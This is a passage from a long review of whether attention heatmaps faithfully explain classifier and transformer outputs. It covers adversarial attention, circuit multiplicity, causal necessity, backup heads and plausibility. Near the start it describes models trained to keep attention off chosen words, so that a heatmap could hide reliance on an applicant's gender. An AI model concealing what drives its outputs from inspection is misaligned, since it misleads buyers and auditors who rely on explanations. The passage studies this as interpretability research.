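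The adversary also matters to people who use a model they did not train. Tutek and Šnajder describe work by Pruthi and colleagues (2019), who trained models to keep their attention off chosen words without losing accuracy. A company could in principle sell a model that relies on an applicant's gender but whose attention heatmap never highlights a gendered word. The heatmap would accurately record which hidden states got the weight, but the buyer would draw the wrong conclusion about which words influenced the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results do not rule this out, because their adversaries show that a training objective can change attention substantially with little loss of performance.

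### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested the adversary's weights by giving them to the simple network, which processes each word in isolation and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. They reasoned that if the adversary's weights were as good an explanation as the original's, the network should do equally well with either set. The table gives its F1 with each.

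| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights did better than the simple network's own on all four datasets, though only by 0.007 on the film sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights contain some measure of word importance that does not depend on the model. The adversary's weights were usually poor guides, and on both film datasets they did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that an adversary loses some of the information about the data that the original model gained by learning to give useful words more weight.

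The adversaries in this table all use $\lambda$ = 0.001, which pushes their attention further from the original model's than that of the adversaries in the earlier table. On diabetes, the adversary was a worse classifier than the original, which may partly explain why its weights were a poor guide. Full film reviews are a cleaner case, because the adversary's own F1 was 0.905 but the simple network guided by its weights reached only 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not report guide scores for the milder adversaries whose F1 did not drop.

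The result is also partly an effect of the method, because training rewarded the adversary for moving attention away from the words to which the original model gave the most weight. If those were the informative words, the adversary was bound to end up on less informative ones. Suppose a review has two strongly negative sentences and the original heatmap shades one of them. A rival heatmap that shades the other could also guide the simple network well, but the adversary's loss doesn't reward that heatmap any more than one that shades commas.

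Anemia may be a case of this kind, since the adversary's weights there were as good a guide as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset, in which most notes belong to the positive class (chronic anemia) and a handful of words indicate it. Because those words are hard to avoid, the adversary stayed slightly closer to the original, with a JSD of about 0.58, while the other adversaries were above 0.61. But 0.58 is still more than four fifths of the maximum. The scores are also hard to tell apart on this dataset, since labelling every note chronic would give an F1 of 0.78. Still, by Wiegreffe and Pinter's own test, the adversary's weights for anemia are a real alternative.

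### Whether a good guide is a faithful explanation

The weights' usefulness to the simple network is only indirect evidence about the LSTM. Suppose an adversary's LSTM, given "a brilliant film", carries the information about "brilliant" to the hidden state at "film", where the attention layer puts nearly all the weight. The weights correctly identify the hidden state the adversary used, but they are a bad guide for the simple network, which receives only the word "film" at that position and cannot determine from it whether the review is favourable.

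Weights can also guide the simple network well without having affected the LSTM's output. Tutek and Šnajder found many texts in which nearly every hidden state leads to the same prediction. For these texts, the LSTM would have given the same answer with almost any weights.

A good guide score is therefore evidence that the heavily weighted hidden states are at informative words, but not that the weights controlled the output. The first point is useful because a heatmap shades words, and the adversary's heatmap would mislead people about which words carry the evidence. Even that inference can fail, because the weights come from a model that has read the whole text. If that model attended to "the" in favourable reviews and to "of" in unfavourable ones, the simple network could learn to tell the reviews apart by this difference and score well, although neither word has anything to do with the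 verdict.

### Equally good models

Many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman discussed this in 2001 under the name Rashomon, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. One consequence, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls "explanatory multiplicity", is that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can give the same input contradictory attributions (scores for how much each part of the input contributed). The two sets of attributions describe different computations, whereas the witnesses in the film describe the same event.

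He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give recent examples of models that behave alike but work differently. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task. To test a set, they replaced its activations with those from a different input and checked whether the network's answer changed to match that input. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set for which this usually works. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate, but the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

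They ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small, an early transformer with 144 attention heads, and on five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other five needed two, and in each exactly one pair was enough. Exclusivity within a model therefore doesn't guarantee exclusivity across models, since each of the five had only one smallest circuit, yet another model could do the task just as well with a circuit of a different size.

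He and colleagues also proved a limit on what can be learned from a model's outputs. They constructed a recurrent network and a chain without loops that respond to every input in the same way after a given delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never tell the two apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. A rival model is thus a serious problem for someone who can see only the outputs, but much less of one for someone who can inspect the network.

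Whether two models have different explanations also depends on how detailed the explanations are. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two step-by-step accounts as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test a method based on this definition, they wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They turned each program into 100 transformers with different weights, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Their method could tell which transformers shared a program by comparing only their internal representations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, transformers with different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while sorting transformers compared with counting transformers scored 0.01.

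By this standard, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary might have the same explanation as the original model. If both models detect words of praise and add up the evidence, but store the results at different positions, they follow the same procedure with different attention weights. JSD cannot distinguish this case from one in which the adversary relies on other words and so follows a different procedure.

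### One model with several explanations

Jain and Wallace's argument depends on a single model having several explanations. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with circuits, in a study described in Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). They trained networks on toy tasks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. A follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers and simpler tasks both led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

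Yavuz tested the same idea on three language models with one to two billion parameters, using riddles that require an intermediate step. In one about *The Lion King*, the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. He chose 12 neurons for each riddle and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate step. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, for example from Scar to Simba. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too.

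These may be parts of one explanation rather than rival explanations, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. Yavuz's other results fit this reading. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred its original answer, and in four of the 13 cases where it strongly preferred that answer. However, he chose the dividing line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the data, and he identified the separate subsets from the models' scores without checking the text the models would generate.

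*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a transformer's accuracy on a task. The theorem assumes that the model contains two such sets of connections whose contributions to the output nearly match, so it does not establish how common this redundancy is.

The most worrying results come from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would reach the same conclusion. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences with a name. About half of them found a circuit, and he turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly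 to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size, but when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, they still differed 27 per cent of the time.

Mahale studied the same model on the same task as He and colleagues. He and colleagues fixed one definition of a circuit, tested the candidate circuits directly and got a definite answer. Mahale varied the definition, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, and got contradictory answers. This suggests that much of the apparent multiplicity comes from slight differences in how a circuit is defined, which does not help a regulator who is not told which definition was used.

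*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that a network need not have one true decomposition into parts, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This allows several explanations of one model, but it does not make them all acceptable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data. If two explanations predict different results for some new input or intervention, an experiment can show that at least one of them is wrong. If their predictions never differ, there seems to be no harm in having both.

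## Causal necessity: whether the output must depend on the attention weights

Anyone who says that a classifier called a review favourable because of the word "brilliant" seems to predict that removing the word would have changed the verdict. If that is true, "brilliant" was causally necessary. A factor is causally sufficient if it is enough to produce the output when other factors change or disappear. A factor can have either property without the other. For example, a front-door key is sufficient but not necessary for getting into a house with a spare key under the mat.

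Both properties can belong to a word, to the hidden state at that word's position, or to the attention weight on that hidden state. If every hidden state in a text leads to the same prediction, no change in the weights can alter it, but changing the text might. Conversely, if an LSTM has carried information about "brilliant" to the comma beside it, removing the attention weight from the comma changes the output, although deleting the comma from the text would hardly matter.

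### Two redundant words

Suppose a classifier has no encoder, so each hidden state depends only on its own word, and it reads the review "dreadful tedious film". A word's output score is the value $z$ would have if that word's state had all the weight. The scores are −4 for "dreadful", −4 for "tedious" and 0 for "film". The table shows what happens when someone changes the weights and scales the remaining ones so that they sum to one.

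| Change | Weights | $z$ | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | −3.84 | 0.021 |
| Remove "dreadful" | 0, 0.92, 0.08 | −3.69 | 0.024 |
| Remove "film" | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Remove "dreadful" and "tedious" | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keep only "dreadful" | 1, 0, 0 | −4 | 0.018 |

Removing "tedious" has the same effect as removing "dreadful". Neither word is necessary for the low probability, because either one alone is sufficient, but removing both would raise it. Yet almost anyone would cite both words to explain the verdict, and the heatmap shades both.

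Removing "dreadful" changes the probability by 0.003, and so does removing "film". A leave-one-out score ignores the direction of the change, so it barely distinguishes a strongly negative word from a neutral one. Attention weights that rank "dreadful" above "film" will therefore agree poorly with these scores, even though that ranking is sensible.

Averaging creates this redundancy, since the average of two scores of −4 is also −4. Setting the weight on "dreadful" to zero without scaling up the others would halve $z$ and raise the probability to 0.13, so the word would seem to matter more. Serrano and Smith scale up the remaining weights because the averaged vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

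In this classifier, removing a word's attention weight and scaling up the remaining weights has the same effect as deleting the word, because a softmax over the remaining words produces the same weights. With an LSTM the effects differ, because deleting a word also changes the hidden states around it.

### Redundant causes in philosophy

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers who study the inside of neural networks take this theory for granted. In most of their experiments, they change one component and check whether the output changes.

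In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Both rocks hit it and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither, which leads to the odd conclusion that neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, they call it preemption. Suzy's rock is then clearly the cause, even though Billy's would have shattered the bottle without it.

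Lewis accepted that something can be a cause without the effect depending on it. In 1986 he allowed a chain of dependences to link the two, but this does not solve the case of the simultaneous rocks, because the shattering depends on neither impact. In 2000 he proposed that a cause influences whether, when or how the effect happens. By that standard, "dreadful" is a cause, because its absence would have raised the probability from 0.021 to 0.024. But it is a very weak cause, no stronger than "film", and the change of 0.003 is within the tolerance of 0.01 that Jain and Wallace set.

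Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition handles such cases better because it allows other factors to change, within limits, before one checks for dependence. Once "tedious" is gone, removing "dreadful" raises the probability from 0.024 to 0.5, so "dreadful" counts as a cause, and so does "tedious" by the same reasoning. Halpern's 2015 revision allows other factors only to be held at their actual values, so the cause is the pair, and each word is part of it. Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) also defined a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. "Dreadful" and "tedious" each get ½, while a word that was necessary by itself would get 1.

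On any of these treatments, if deleting a word changes the output, the word mattered, provided that the method of deletion is sound, but if the output stays the same, the word may still have been one of several causes. Testing larger sets of words soon takes a lot of computation. A review of 179 tokens contains 15,931 pairs and 939,929 triples, and even testing every triple may not be enough, because the review may well have more than three strongly negative words.

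Mueller recommends removing a component where it is active and also activating it where it is inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears. The second step tests sufficiency. In the three-word review, keeping only "dreadful" gives 0.018 and keeping only "film" gives 0.5, so the test distinguishes the two words. But sufficiency tests miss effects that depend on a combination of words. In "not bad", perhaps neither word alone leads to a favourable verdict.

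It is unclear how often exact redundancy occurs. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that causes in a network usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. But he notes that researchers often discard effects below a set threshold, so they can still miss real causes.

Causal dependence also does not always pass along a chain. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. She survived because she ducked, and ducked because of the boulder, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, deleting "dreadful" raises the weight on "tedious" from 0.48 to 0.92, which keeps the probability low. The probability would have been 0.13 if the freed weight had gone to "film". Yet the output hardly depends on whether "dreadful" is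 there. Showing that a word affects the weights, and that the weights affect the output, therefore does not show that the word affects the output.

### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace tried a simpler test before they searched for adversarial attention weights. They ran the classifier on a text, held the hidden states fixed, and randomly shuffled the attention weights across positions. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance (TVD).

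For the review in which the heatmap singles out "waste", the median change in the prediction was 0.006, for example from 0.01 to 0.016. For many texts in their datasets, shuffling the weights changed the prediction little even when one weight was very high. The main exception was again hospital notes that indicate diabetes, where shuffling usually changed the prediction a great deal. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the predictions for questions about CNN articles were also hard to manipulate by shuffling.

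A shuffle keeps every word and hidden state, so it tests only whether the output depends on which word gets which weight. It can also detect a dependence that removing single weights misses. For example, the weights of "dreadful tedious film" can be arranged in six ways. In two of them, "film" keeps its 0.04 and nothing changes. In the other four, "film" gets 0.48 and the probability rises to 0.11. The median TVD is therefore 0.09, compared with 0.003 for removing the weight on either "dreadful" or "tedious".

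Shuffling the weights would have had no effect if the hidden state at "film" had also scored −4. Tutek and Šnajder found that many LSTM classifiers are close to this case. A small median change in output is then evidence that the hidden states are interchangeable. This counts against the heatmap, because the dark word was no more necessary than the others, but it doesn't show which words the encoder relied on to produce those hidden states.

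### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith removed weights instead of moving them. They tested classifiers that sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews on a five- or ten-point scale. Some models had attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences, while others had a single attention layer over all the words. They changed only the last attention layer and left the hidden states as they were.

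Serrano and Smith first removed the highest weight in a text and compared the effect with that of removing a random one. Removing the highest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and most exceptions were near ties. However, the difference was often tiny, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, removing the top sentence changed the decision for only about 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. They found this surprising, since attention in these models is typically spread over ten sentences or fewer.

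They then removed weights from highest to lowest until the decision changed, and repeated this with three other orders (random, gradient, and gradient times weight). The gradient is how fast the model's confidence in its decision rises with each weight. Removing weights in attention order usually changed the decision sooner than random order did, but later than gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, gradient order needed fewer removals than attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where gradient order needed fewer removals were at least 1.6 times as numerous as those where attention order did.

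Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign, which attention weights lack. If a sentence counts against the decision, the gradient order removes it late, whereas the attention order may remove it first. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their definition of importance is strict and that one could instead count items that influence the output in any direction.

Their ideal explanation is the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision. Such a set is close to what Halpern's revised definition would call a cause. The items in it are jointly necessary, even if none is necessary alone.

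Models with a recurrent encoder and attention over all the words usually had hundreds of weights, and many decisions did not change until most of these had been removed, starting with the highest. This shows that the heavily weighted items were unnecessary and that a short list of them leaves out much of the support for the decision. It does not show, as Serrano and Smith infer, that these items were often not the reason for the decision. If a review contains twelve damning sentences, the first one removed is as much a reason as the twelfth.

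Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, where each hidden state contains information only from nearby words, than with a recurrent one. Without an encoder they changed sooner still, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient or better. This suggests that recurrent encoders copy the evidence from a few words into many hidden states. A single word could then be necessary for the decision even though no single hidden state is. An experiment on the weights alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the words themselves are redundant.

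### Equal weights for every word

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the tasks need attention at all. They trained a version of the LSTM classifier whose attention weights were always equal and compared it with the ordinary one. The table shows F1 for their six datasets.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
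| Chronic or acute anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They drop the last two datasets from their later experiments and keep the film sentences as a borderline case. They also reject Jain and Wallace's experiments on the two dropped datasets as evidence against attention, because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention can explain a model's output.

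But the table shows what the tasks require, not how a particular model produced its output, which is what an explanation has to describe. A model may have relied on its attention weights even if the task could perhaps have been done just as well without them.

The same can happen in a classifier. Suppose only one word of a ten-word review is informative. One classifier gives that word a weight of 0.9, and the word's hidden state has an output score of 3, so $z = 2.7$ and the probability of "favourable" is 0.94. A second classifier, trained with equal weights, gives the word 0.1 but has learned an output score of 27, so $z$ is again 2.7. The task does not need attention, since both classifiers do equally well. But the first classifier's high probability does depend on its weights, because replacing them with equal ones lowers $z$ to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57.

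Real classifiers show a similar gap. F1 fell by about 2 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with equal weights on full film reviews, but by 10 when Tutek and Šnajder put equal weights into an already trained classifier. Attention was almost unnecessary for learning the task, but a classifier that had learned to use it depended on it much more.

A model can also need attention for a task as a whole without needing it for a particular output. Attention helps most on the Diabetes task, yet shuffling the weights made little difference when the classifier predicted that a patient did not have the disease.

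The equal-weights test is still useful for choosing datasets on which to study attention, because it shows where learning good weights is worthwhile. But if shuffling a news classifier's attention weights leaves its output unchanged, a heatmap that presents one word as decisive is wrong about that classifier, even if the test shows that the task doesn't need learned weights.

### Whether anyone can intervene on attention alone

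Grimsley and colleagues deny an assumption behind all these experiments, that changing the attention weights can reveal something about causes. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must let people work out how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different.

Under the conditions they describe, the factors must be quantities that someone can change, and the evidence must come from changing them and recording the results. Changing a factor must change the outcome, and the intervention must be surgical, meaning that the other relevant variables stay constant.

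They explain this last condition with two diagrams. In the first, A affects C both directly and through B, so measuring A's effect on C requires holding B constant. In the second, D affects H only through other variables. Holding all of these constant prevents changes in D from changing H, so they conclude that no surgical intervention can explain how D is related to H.

Grimsley and colleagues accept that the 2019 experiments fit the account in other respects, since they produce data and draw causal conclusions from what happens under altered weights. They object that attention receives the results of many earlier calculations, so the relevant system includes the earlier layers, and the experiments hold only some of its variables constant. They interpret Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about weights inserted by hand as an implicit version of the same objection. They also note that the output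 does not change smoothly with the weights, especially when the output is a category. They conclude that attention is "by definition" not explanation, and they call the causal stories people tell with it "causal fake news".

Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states once, then reused them with the same output layer for every shuffle of the attention weights. The main objection to the experiment concerns what they held constant. But apart from the weights, nothing else in the classifier affects the output, so it is hard to see how the intervention could have isolated the weights better. Mueller makes the general point that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation and can read every value in it.

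The condition also seems too strict as the second diagram presents it. Flipping a light switch explains why a lamp came on, even though the switch works only through the current and could not light the lamp if the current were held constant. In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward requires that an intervention change the factor, override whatever normally sets it, affect the outcome only through the factor, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. He allows the steps between the factor and the outcome to vary freely.

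Shuffling the weights meets these four requirements. It sets the weights, overrides the attention layer, leaves every other route to the output untouched, and chooses the new positions at random. The search for adversarial attention weights arguably fails the last requirement, because it picks the weights based on the hidden states, which also affect the output. That failure matters when estimating how much the weights usually influence the output, but less when showing that at least one alternative set of weights exists.

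The objection about smoothness is weak. The classifier's probability varies smoothly with the weights, but its predicted category jumps at some point, as the lamp does.

Grimsley and colleagues also argue that explanation becomes impossible once a causal chain has more variables than a person could follow. That many variables would limit how much of the full chain people can understand, but many causal explanations are short. For example, people can understand and test the claim that "the verdict would have been different without these two sentences", even if the network has millions of parameters.

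Their narrower conclusion, that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a model's behaviour, holds up better. A word affects the output through both the hidden states and the attention weights. Suppose "pleasant", with an output score of 1 and an attention weight of 0.1, replaces "dreadful" in the three-word review. The weights of "tedious" and "film" become 0.83 and 0.07, and the probability of "favourable" rises from 0.021 to 0.038. The table shows the effect of each route separately.

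| What changes | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| Only the hidden state | 0.19 |
| Only the weights | 0.024 |
| Both | 0.038 |

The new hidden state alone would have made a large difference, but the classifier also moved its attention to "tedious". Experiments that change only the weights measure only the second effect, while a heatmap over words seems to describe both. Grimsley and colleagues are right that the earlier layers belong in the explanation. But anyone with access to the network can compute every row of this table, so including those layers doesn't rule out a causal explanation.

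### Explanations without causes

Since they reject causal explanation for attention, Grimsley and colleagues recommend several non-causal kinds. A mathematical explanation shows that something had to be so. For example, the way the bridges of Königsberg connected the parts of the city made it impossible to cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. A structural-model explanation uses a scientific model of a phenomenon and argues that the model fits the case. A minimal-model explanation shows why the differences between several systems don't affect a behaviour they share.

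Some of these kinds of explanation fit the 2019 results well. Counting how many weights are free to vary gives a mathematical explanation of why Jain and Wallace's search could find alternatives. The similarity of the hidden states in a text gives something like a minimal-model explanation of why shuffling the weights has little effect.

However, these explanations are about classes of models, and people usually want a heatmap to explain one output. Grimsley and colleagues say that explainable systems should give people steps they can take to change a decision, such as a refused loan. Only an account of how the decision could have been different can supply such steps, and on Woodward's theory that is a causal explanation. Grimsley and colleagues also acknowledge that most theories of explanation, including non-causal ones, need separate statements or causes that people can understand, and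 that neural networks may not provide these.

### Interventions on attention heads

Work on transformers has mostly moved from changing attention weights to removing whole attention heads, which is called ablation. Researchers may replace a head's output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another input. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and describe it as a move from observing attention to testing causes. They point out that ablation mainly tests necessity. It can show that a head contributes to an output, but not that the head fully explains it.

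Ablating a head also removes more than its weights, because its output loses the vectors that the head averages. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* describes a test closer to those of 2019, which replaces the weights of chosen heads with equal weights over the current position and all earlier ones. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test, it intervenes on a model that has already learned to use attention.

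A head with very selective attention may have little effect on the output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In its first layer, two heads concentrated their attention about equally, with entropy scores between 0.22 and 0.24 (low entropy means that a few positions get most of the weight). Ablating one had a large effect, but ablating the other did not.

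A head can matter to the output even if the model copes without it. Kadem and Zheng report that studies have found heads with specialised functions, but that most heads can be removed without catastrophic loss. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, and found heads that copy that name into the answer. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup heads, took over some of their function. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

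Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption, with the main heads as Suzy and the backups as Billy. Testing each head separately would find the main heads but miss the backups, whose effects appear only after the main heads are ablated. He thinks preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and look for others that start to matter.

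Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components are inactive until something fails. They had four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge pairs of factual statements as true or false, with the statements in each pair differing in only one fact. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values between those for the true and false statements, and measured how much later units contributed to the verdict at each value.

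A backup that switches on only after a failure should contribute nothing new until the main signal drops below some level, whereas a unit that always responds to the signal should change steadily with it. Of the 81 later units that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and their responses were close to a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three values, and these lines predicted the contributions at two values in between with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. Fifty-two of the 68 units worked against the main neurons even in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights.

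On this account, ablating a head also removes a response that was already opposing it. Suppose the head adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and a later unit responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 3. That fall correctly measures how much the answer depended on the head, but it understates what the head contributed, and an observer might mistake the 2-point difference for later units compensating for the loss.

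This explanation is less certain for backup heads in general. Ahmad and colleagues ran their main experiments on one task and chose later units that affected vocabulary words for truth or falsity. On the GPT-2 small task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights, but the other three may be doing something else.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M, a small language model. When the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another, the heads that normally suppress copied words lost almost all of their suppressing effect, which would offset some of the loss. The backup heads also contributed more. They did not do so when the researchers left the retrieval heads in place and only cut their direct input to selected later heads, so the backup response must depend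 on some less direct route.

If ablating a single head changes little, there are therefore at least three possible explanations. The model may not have used the head, other heads may already have been doing the same work, or a later unit may have been cancelling part of the head's contribution. Removing several heads together can reveal redundancy, and setting the head's output to a series of intermediate values, as Ahmad and colleagues did with neurons, can help detect cancellation.

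## Plausibility: whether convincing people has worth of its own

Researchers can test whether attention weights are accurate, unique or causally necessary without showing a heatmap to anyone, but plausibility depends on readers. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the 2019 experiments did not address plausibility, and that only human evaluation could settle whether a heatmap is plausible. It is less obvious what to ask the evaluators, because people can find an explanation convincing in more than one way.

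### Sense, agreement and persuasion

Suppose a classifier reads "brilliant acting, but I left halfway" and wrongly calls the review favourable. Its heatmap shades "brilliant".

This heatmap is a plausible explanation because a reader can see how a classifier might get from "brilliant" to "favourable". Researchers usually measure plausibility by showing people an output with its explanation and asking whether the explanation is reasonable.

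The heatmap does not match the words people would mark as evidence of the reviewer's opinion, which would probably be "left halfway". To measure agreement, researchers collect such marks in advance and calculate how much the explanation overlaps with them. One common score divides the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. If an explanation picks out four words, people marked three, and two are in both sets, the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

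One reader might see "brilliant" highlighted in the heatmap and accept the classification, while another might realise that the classifier had missed the end of the sentence. Researchers measure persuasion by asking people how much they trust the system or its output after seeing the explanation.

Papers sometimes define one of these properties and measure another. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility in terms of persuasion, as how convincing an explanation is about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. But they note that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing highlighted words with the words people marked, which is agreement, or by asking people for their opinion, which could capture any of the three.

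### Rationales that need not be accurate

Riedl gives the main argument that a plausible explanation can have value without being accurate. People explain their own actions with after-the-fact stories and accept such stories from others, while an accurate account can be useless to them. In Riedl's example, an agent that learned by trial and error could truthfully report that, over many trials, its chosen action had proved the most likely to maximise future reward in similar situations. That report would not help an owner whose robot has just dropped a plate.

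According to Riedl, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), which he wrote with Upol Ehsan and others, found that human-like rationales gave non-experts feelings of trust, rapport, familiarity and comfort when they operated autonomous systems. These are measures of persuasion. Trust helps users only if the system deserves it, and a rationale that has little to do with how the system works could be just as comforting when the system is about to fail.

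Riedl's argument also requires more accurate explanations than it first seems to. He wants users to be able to correct a system or seek compensation when it goes wrong, and writes that they must first learn whether the cause was a faulty sensor, a faulty moving part, a wrong or incomplete model, or biased data. Users cannot learn this from an explanation that merely resembles what a person would have said.

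*Rationalization* (2017), an earlier paper on the same technique, states that the generated text need not reflect the true decision process but must give some insight into what the agent is doing. *Automated Rationale Generation* accepts lower accuracy in exchange for speed, since the technique is meant for people and agents working together in real time, and suggests adding other kinds of explanation where people need technical detail. So the researchers who developed rationales treat inaccuracy as a drawback that is sometimes acceptable.

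### Checking a model against what people know

Another argument for plausibility is that experts can check an explanation they understand. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a user who doesn't know the right answer and wants a model's advice. If the explanation highlights punctuation and the user thinks content words should matter, the user can trust the model less. In a dispute, someone could object that the model wrongly ignored a particular passage.

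Such checks require an explanation that is accurate as well as understandable. If a heatmap of a hospital note shades the name of the hospital, a doctor learns that the model may be predicting diabetes from where the patient was treated. The heatmap is valuable because no doctor would have marked that name. A method that always shaded the words doctors expect would pass every check, even when the model had relied on other words.

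Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, calls agreement with human rationales the "more principled" standard for high-stakes applications where people must be able to interpret the model. He repeats two familiar complaints about tests of faithfulness, that removing words creates unnatural texts and that redundancy can hide a word's importance. He adds that nobody knows the true explanation, which would be needed to validate the tests, whereas human rationales at least provide a fixed reference.

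All three problems are real, and they show that faithfulness is hard to measure. But measuring agreement, even very precisely, is not a substitute for measuring faithfulness.

Mihaila's own method, ExpNet, is a small network trained to predict which words people would mark. For each token, it receives 24 attention weights from the last layer of BERT. Each of the layer's 12 heads supplies two, one from a special marker at the start of the input to the token and one from the token back to the marker. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for how well the marked words matched the words people marked.

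| Task | Random marks | BERT's last-layer attention | Best established method | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film sentences | 0.258 | 0.327 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.387 | 0.353 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| Hate speech | 0.293 | 0.362 | 0.396 | 0.473 |

Random marks scored higher than all twelve established methods on grammatical errors, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. Someone who judged explanations by agreement alone would have no reason to prefer any of the twelve to random marks, which contain no information about the model.

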